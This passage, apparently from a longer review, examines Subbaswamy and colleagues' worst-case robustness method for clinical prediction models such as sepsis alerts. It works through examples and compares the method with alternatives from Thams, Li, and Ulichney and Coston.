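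The threshold result also shows how small the loss of accuracy was. In the preprint, the classical model's estimated worst-case error rate was about 2.1% when α was 0.65. The worst 35% of patients cannot contain more errors than the whole dataset, so the error rate without any shift must have been at least 0.35 × 2.1%, or 0.74%. Accuracy without shift was therefore between 97.9% and 99.3%. Provided the revision left the curve much the same, the estimated decline between no shift and Hospital B's position was less than 1.4 percentage points. "Small" is a fair description of that decline, but the number of errors could have more than doubled. The 0.35 points that the model might have lost at Hospital B because of higher prevalence would also be a substantial part of that decline.

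Under a covariate shift, which the preprint calls a marginal shift, both models fell below the threshold. The preprint used this result to argue that testing the wrong kind of shift can mislead a reviewer, who would have rejected the robust model too if this had been the only test. The argument is sound in principle, but a covariate shift can also raise prevalence. In a population with more sepsis, even a model that never predicts sepsis would score below the fixed 97.9% threshold, so the two models' failure could partly reflect the sicker population.

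Dropping the threshold was defensible, because the threshold could reject useful models as well as accept poor ones. The sepsis experiments loosely follow the set-up of an earlier alert by Giannini and colleagues. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025), that alert caught 26% of severe sepsis and septic shock cases with a specificity of 98%, meaning it wrongly flagged 2% of other patients. At Hospital A's prevalence, a model with those rates would be about 96.5% accurate and would fail the preprint's test, while a model that never raised an alarm would meet it exactly.

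## Are the worst cases realistic, and how does the method compare with alternatives?

A poor worst-case result matters only if a real hospital could resemble the worst case. Subbaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only reweight cases already in the test data, and that a shift represents a change of policy only if Z contains the variables that govern W.

Reweighting becomes unreliable even for events that do occur in the data, if they are uncommon. Doctors at Hospital A ordered lactate tests in 11% of visits. The permitted shifts include a hospital that tests everyone only if the sample proportion is 0.11 or less. That leaves at most 1,100 of the 10,000 evaluation patients, about 23 of them with sepsis. Some other measures of distance between distributions, such as the Wasserstein distance, allow values that don't appear in the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues mention them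 as a possible extension but note that they are hard to compute.

The causal condition probably fails in the sepsis experiments, because Z left out vital signs. Suppose doctors order lactate tests more readily for patients with a fast heart rate. Among patients of the same age, gender and disease status, tested patients will then tend to have faster heart rates than untested ones. A subsample with more tested patients will therefore contain more patients with fast heart rates, although a new ordering policy would not change anyone's heart rate on arrival. This is an inference from the set-up. Subbaswamy and colleagues do not report such an effect, and their causal diagram rules it out.

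The distortion could be large. In the 1,000-patient example, suppose 300 of the 900 well patients have a fast heart rate, and doctors tested 150 of them and 30 of the other 600. The worst half of the data includes all 180 tested well patients and 270 of the 720 untested ones. If those 270 are typical of the untested, the share of well patients with a fast heart rate rises from 33% to 46%. Patients with a fast heart rate presumably look more like sepsis cases, so the estimate would mix the effect of a new policy with the effect of having more patients who are hard to diagnose.

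Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) describe a similar case in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*. If doctors consider both age and disease when they order a test, but the analyst conditions only on disease, the shift also changes the patients' ages. Adding the missing variable to Z solves the problem, but for vital signs the reviewer would need readings from before each order. The sepsis data summarize vital signs over the whole available record, so some readings may reflect treatment given after the test.

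### When the worst case reverses medical judgment

Thams and colleagues object that the worst case can be implausible even when Z contains the right variables. In their simulation, half of the patients are sick, and doctors test 27% of the healthy and 73% of the sick. The model predicts no disease for anyone without a test and treats a test order as evidence of disease. For any sample proportion below 0.27, the worst case is a hospital where doctors test all of the healthy patients and none of the sick ones. The model's accuracy there is 16%, compared with 75% on the original data.

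This follows from the 1/(1−α) cap on reweighting. Testing among the healthy can rise from 27% to 27%/(1−α), which reaches 100% when 1−α is 0.27. The untested share of the sick also starts at 27%, so it reaches 100% at the same point. Both changes increase the loss, because the model misses every untested sick patient and, by the simulation's formulas, wrongly diagnoses about 69% of tested healthy ones. The same formulas give the testing rates for milder shifts:

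| Sample proportion (1−α) | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested | All patients tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 36% | 64% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 46% | 50% |
| Below 0.27 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

At any sample proportion below about 0.54, doctors in the worst case test healthy patients more often than sick ones.

The 1,000-patient example reaches the same extreme at 1−α = 0.2, where the subsample must contain 20 sick patients and 180 well ones. The data include 40 untested sick patients and 180 tested well ones, so every sick patient in the subsample can be untested and every well patient tested. The model makes 12 + 27 = 39 errors on average on these 200 patients, so the worst-case risk is 39/200 = 0.195, about two and a half times the original loss.

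The sepsis experiments may contain a similar reversal. Subbaswamy and colleagues refer to settings where the correlation between sepsis and test orders is small or negative. A negative correlation would mean that doctors order tests less often for sepsis patients than for other patients.

### Possible replies

A reviewer could choose α to match a plausible test-ordering rate, as the 2021 paper did with Hospital B's 23% and the preprint did with its 50% cap. But an overall rate does not show who gets the tests. In the simulation by Thams and colleagues, the overall rate stays at 50% for every sample proportion because testing rises among the healthy by as much as it falls among the sick.

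The worst half of the 1,000-patient example has an ordering rate of 38%, up from 24%. A hospital that tests more freely could reach almost the same rate by doubling every patient's odds of a test (the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it). It would then test 75% of sick patients and 33% of well ones, and the model's loss would be 0.087. In the worst half, doctors test 20% of the sick and 40% of the well, and the loss is 0.117. A reviewer who judged the worst half realistic from its overall rate alone would therefore expect about four times as much additional loss as the doubled odds would cause.

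A more informative check is to calculate the ordering rate separately for sick and well patients in each worst subsample. This is easy because the Worst-Case Sampler already marks the patients it selects. Clinicians can then judge whether any hospital would order tests that way. If the pattern is implausible, the reviewer can only reduce the size of the shift, because the method has no setting that excludes a particular pattern.

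Adding variables to Z can exclude some patterns if those variables predict who gets tested. Suppose that 50 of the 100 sick patients have obvious symptoms and 50 have subtle ones, and that doctors tested 48 of the first group and 12 of the second. With symptoms in Z and 1−α = 0.2, the subsample must keep ten patients from each group. Only two patients with obvious symptoms went untested, so at least eight of the ten kept from that group must have had the test. In the worst case, testing among the sick then falls to 40% instead of zero. But the helper models have more to estimate, and the estimate for patients with obvious symptoms and no test is based on two people.

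Users can also treat the result as a warning about conditions under which the model performs badly, which can be useful even if those conditions are unlikely. Plausibility matters less when the result is good. If the model's loss is acceptable in the worst case, where doctors test the wrong patients, it is acceptable under every other change within the same limit. The objection by Thams and colleagues therefore weakens a failing result much more than a passing one, provided the user has specified the right kind of shift.

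Developers may find it hard to fix a failing result by retraining. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested several training methods, including DRO, that aim to improve the worst result among groups of patients. They defined the groups by age, sex, and race or ethnicity, and used five prediction tasks from three databases of health records. With few exceptions, no method beat standard training on all the data. They concluded that improving results for particular groups might require more data or less noisy prediction problems.

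### What each alternative requires

Other methods differ mainly in what the user has to know in advance.

| Method | What the user supplies | What the method estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Subbaswamy and colleagues | Immutable and mutable variables; a sample proportion | Worst-case risk when P(W \| Z) changes |
| Thams and colleagues | The distributions that may change; a formula for the change; limits on its parameters | The most damaging change of that form, and its loss |
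| Li and colleagues | Attributes that define subpopulations; a minimum size or a maximum acceptable loss | The highest loss in any subpopulation of that size, or the smallest size that meets the standard |
| *Beyond the Training Distribution* | Inputs from the target population; test data with at least some outcomes | The model's loss in that population |

#### Shifts with a chosen form

Thams and colleagues let the user specify how the testing policy may change. In their simulation, they add δ₀ + δ₁Y to the log-odds that a patient is tested, where Y is 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones. Changing δ₀ changes the testing rate for everyone, while changing δ₁ changes it only for the sick.

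They then show how a developer and clinicians might refine the limits together. With no limits, the worst case is the complete reversal, with 16% accuracy. Restricting δ₁ to values between −1 and 1 raises the worst-case accuracy to 50%, but in that worst case nobody is tested. Finally, they set δ₁ to zero and allow the overall testing rate to fall from 50% to no lower than 30%, which raises the worst-case accuracy to 69%.

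This gives the user much more control than a single sample proportion, but the reassuring final figure depends on the restrictions. With δ₁ fixed at zero, the analysis cannot detect the harm done when a hospital cuts testing mainly among sick patients. Thams and colleagues warn that their method can create false confidence if the user's chosen shifts omit important real changes, and they describe the two approaches as complementary.

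Searching for the worst parameters can be difficult, so they approximate the loss near the original data with a quadratic. For a single change δ in everyone's log-odds, it is

E_δ[loss] ≈ E[loss] + aδ + ½bδ²

The coefficient a is the covariance between the loss and the test order among patients with the same Z, averaged over Z. It is positive if, on average, more testing would raise the loss. The coefficient b is the corresponding average covariance between the loss and the squared difference between the order and its expected value. Both can be estimated from the original data without reweighting.

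In the 1,000-patient example, a is about 0.0091 and b is about 0.0132. Doubling the odds means setting δ to ln 2, or about 0.69. The formula then gives a loss of 0.0869, compared with a true loss of 0.0870. For a tenfold increase in the odds, it gives 0.133, while the true loss is 0.124.

Thams and colleagues also tested the approximation on a classifier of computer-generated faces, with 31 parameters that controlled how attributes such as baldness and glasses varied together. For small shifts, the approximation found a more damaging change than a search based on reweighting in 96% of simulations, and took an average of 0.01 seconds rather than 2.14. But for the largest shifts it found, it predicted an average accuracy of 47% when the true figure was 65%. Reweighting gave a much closer estimate of 63% for the same shifts.

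#### Subpopulations of a given size

Li and colleagues, who also dispute the 2021 estimator's debiasing, hold no variables fixed. Their α, the size of the subpopulation, corresponds to 1−α in the 2021 method. Their approach cannot isolate a change in how doctors order tests, but it suits questions about whether a model performs poorly for some group of people. Users need not ask whether doctors would ever adopt a particular policy, because the result concerns people already in the data.

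They suggest choosing the size from a known group. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, a developer might want good performance for patients aged 50 or over of every race. The smallest of these groups makes up 5% of the data, so the developer would set the size at 5%. Li and colleagues compared four dosing models and found that losses in the worst 5% were up to six times the average.

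A developer who cannot choose a subpopulation size can set a maximum acceptable loss instead. The "certificate of robustness" is the smallest size at which the worst-case loss stays within that limit, so a smaller value is better. In the 1,000-patient example, if the maximum acceptable loss is 0.15 and the attributes are diagnosis and test order, the certificate is about 0.44.

A reviewer could apply the same idea to the 2021 method. With disease status fixed, the threshold falls to 0.325, because a rise in prevalence no longer adds to the loss. But no sick patient in the subsample at that threshold has had a test. With the certificate, the reviewer doesn't have to choose α beforehand, but still has to decide whether the shift at the threshold is plausible.

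Li and colleagues also compared their results with later data. They evaluated four models that identify land use in satellite images, all 59% to 61% accurate on images taken up to 2013. One model had the lowest average loss, but a model that used CLIP, a system trained on 400 million image-text pairs, performed best on the worst subpopulations. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was 56% accurate and the others were 51% to 53% accurate. In Africa, where all four did worst, the CLIP model was 38% accurate and the others were 31% to 33% accurate.

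The worst-case analysis identified the best model without using the later images. This is a more demanding test than the sepsis paper's comparison with one hospital, although it covers only four models and one dataset. The result supports using worst cases to rank models, but does not show that the estimated losses were accurate.

#### A known target population

If a hospital knows where it will use a model, it may prefer an estimate for that setting to a worst case. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, from June 2026, Annie Ulichney and Amanda Coston provide such an estimate that allows for outcomes missing from the original data. For example, a hospital only learns that a patient has high troponin, a marker of heart damage, if a doctor orders the test.

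The estimator gives more weight to patients who resemble those at the target hospital and to patients whose outcomes doctors were unlikely to record. It also uses a fitted model of the loss and corrects for errors in that model. Ulichney and Coston tested it with real intensive-care patient data and simulated outcomes. It had the least bias of four estimators at all three hospitals whose patients differed from those in the original data. At one of them, the uncertainty was too large to tell which estimator had the smallest overall error.

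The method assumes covariate shift, so it does not suit a model that uses test orders as an input if the ordering policy changes. In the 1,000-patient example, 25% of tested patients are sick, but only 5% are in the worst half with disease status fixed, so a test order is weaker evidence of disease there. When Ulichney and Coston changed the relation between inputs and outcomes in simulations, all the estimators became increasingly biased.

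Missing outcomes could also distort the results of the 2021 method, which needs a correct outcome for every test case. If doctors discover a disease mainly by testing for it, the records will label some untested sick patients as healthy. A shift toward less testing would give these mistaken labels more weight, and the method could count the model as correct when it misses the same cases the doctors missed.

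### Uptake

Subbaswamy and colleagues published their code and hoped that procedures like theirs would become standard practice. The FDA supported the paper with a $97,144 award, although the paper states that its contents do not represent an FDA endorsement.

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the paper as a "metric use case." The OECD says it does not vet or endorse the tools and metrics in the catalogue. The entry may help reviewers find the method, but it doesn't show that a regulator or hospital has used the method to assess a model.
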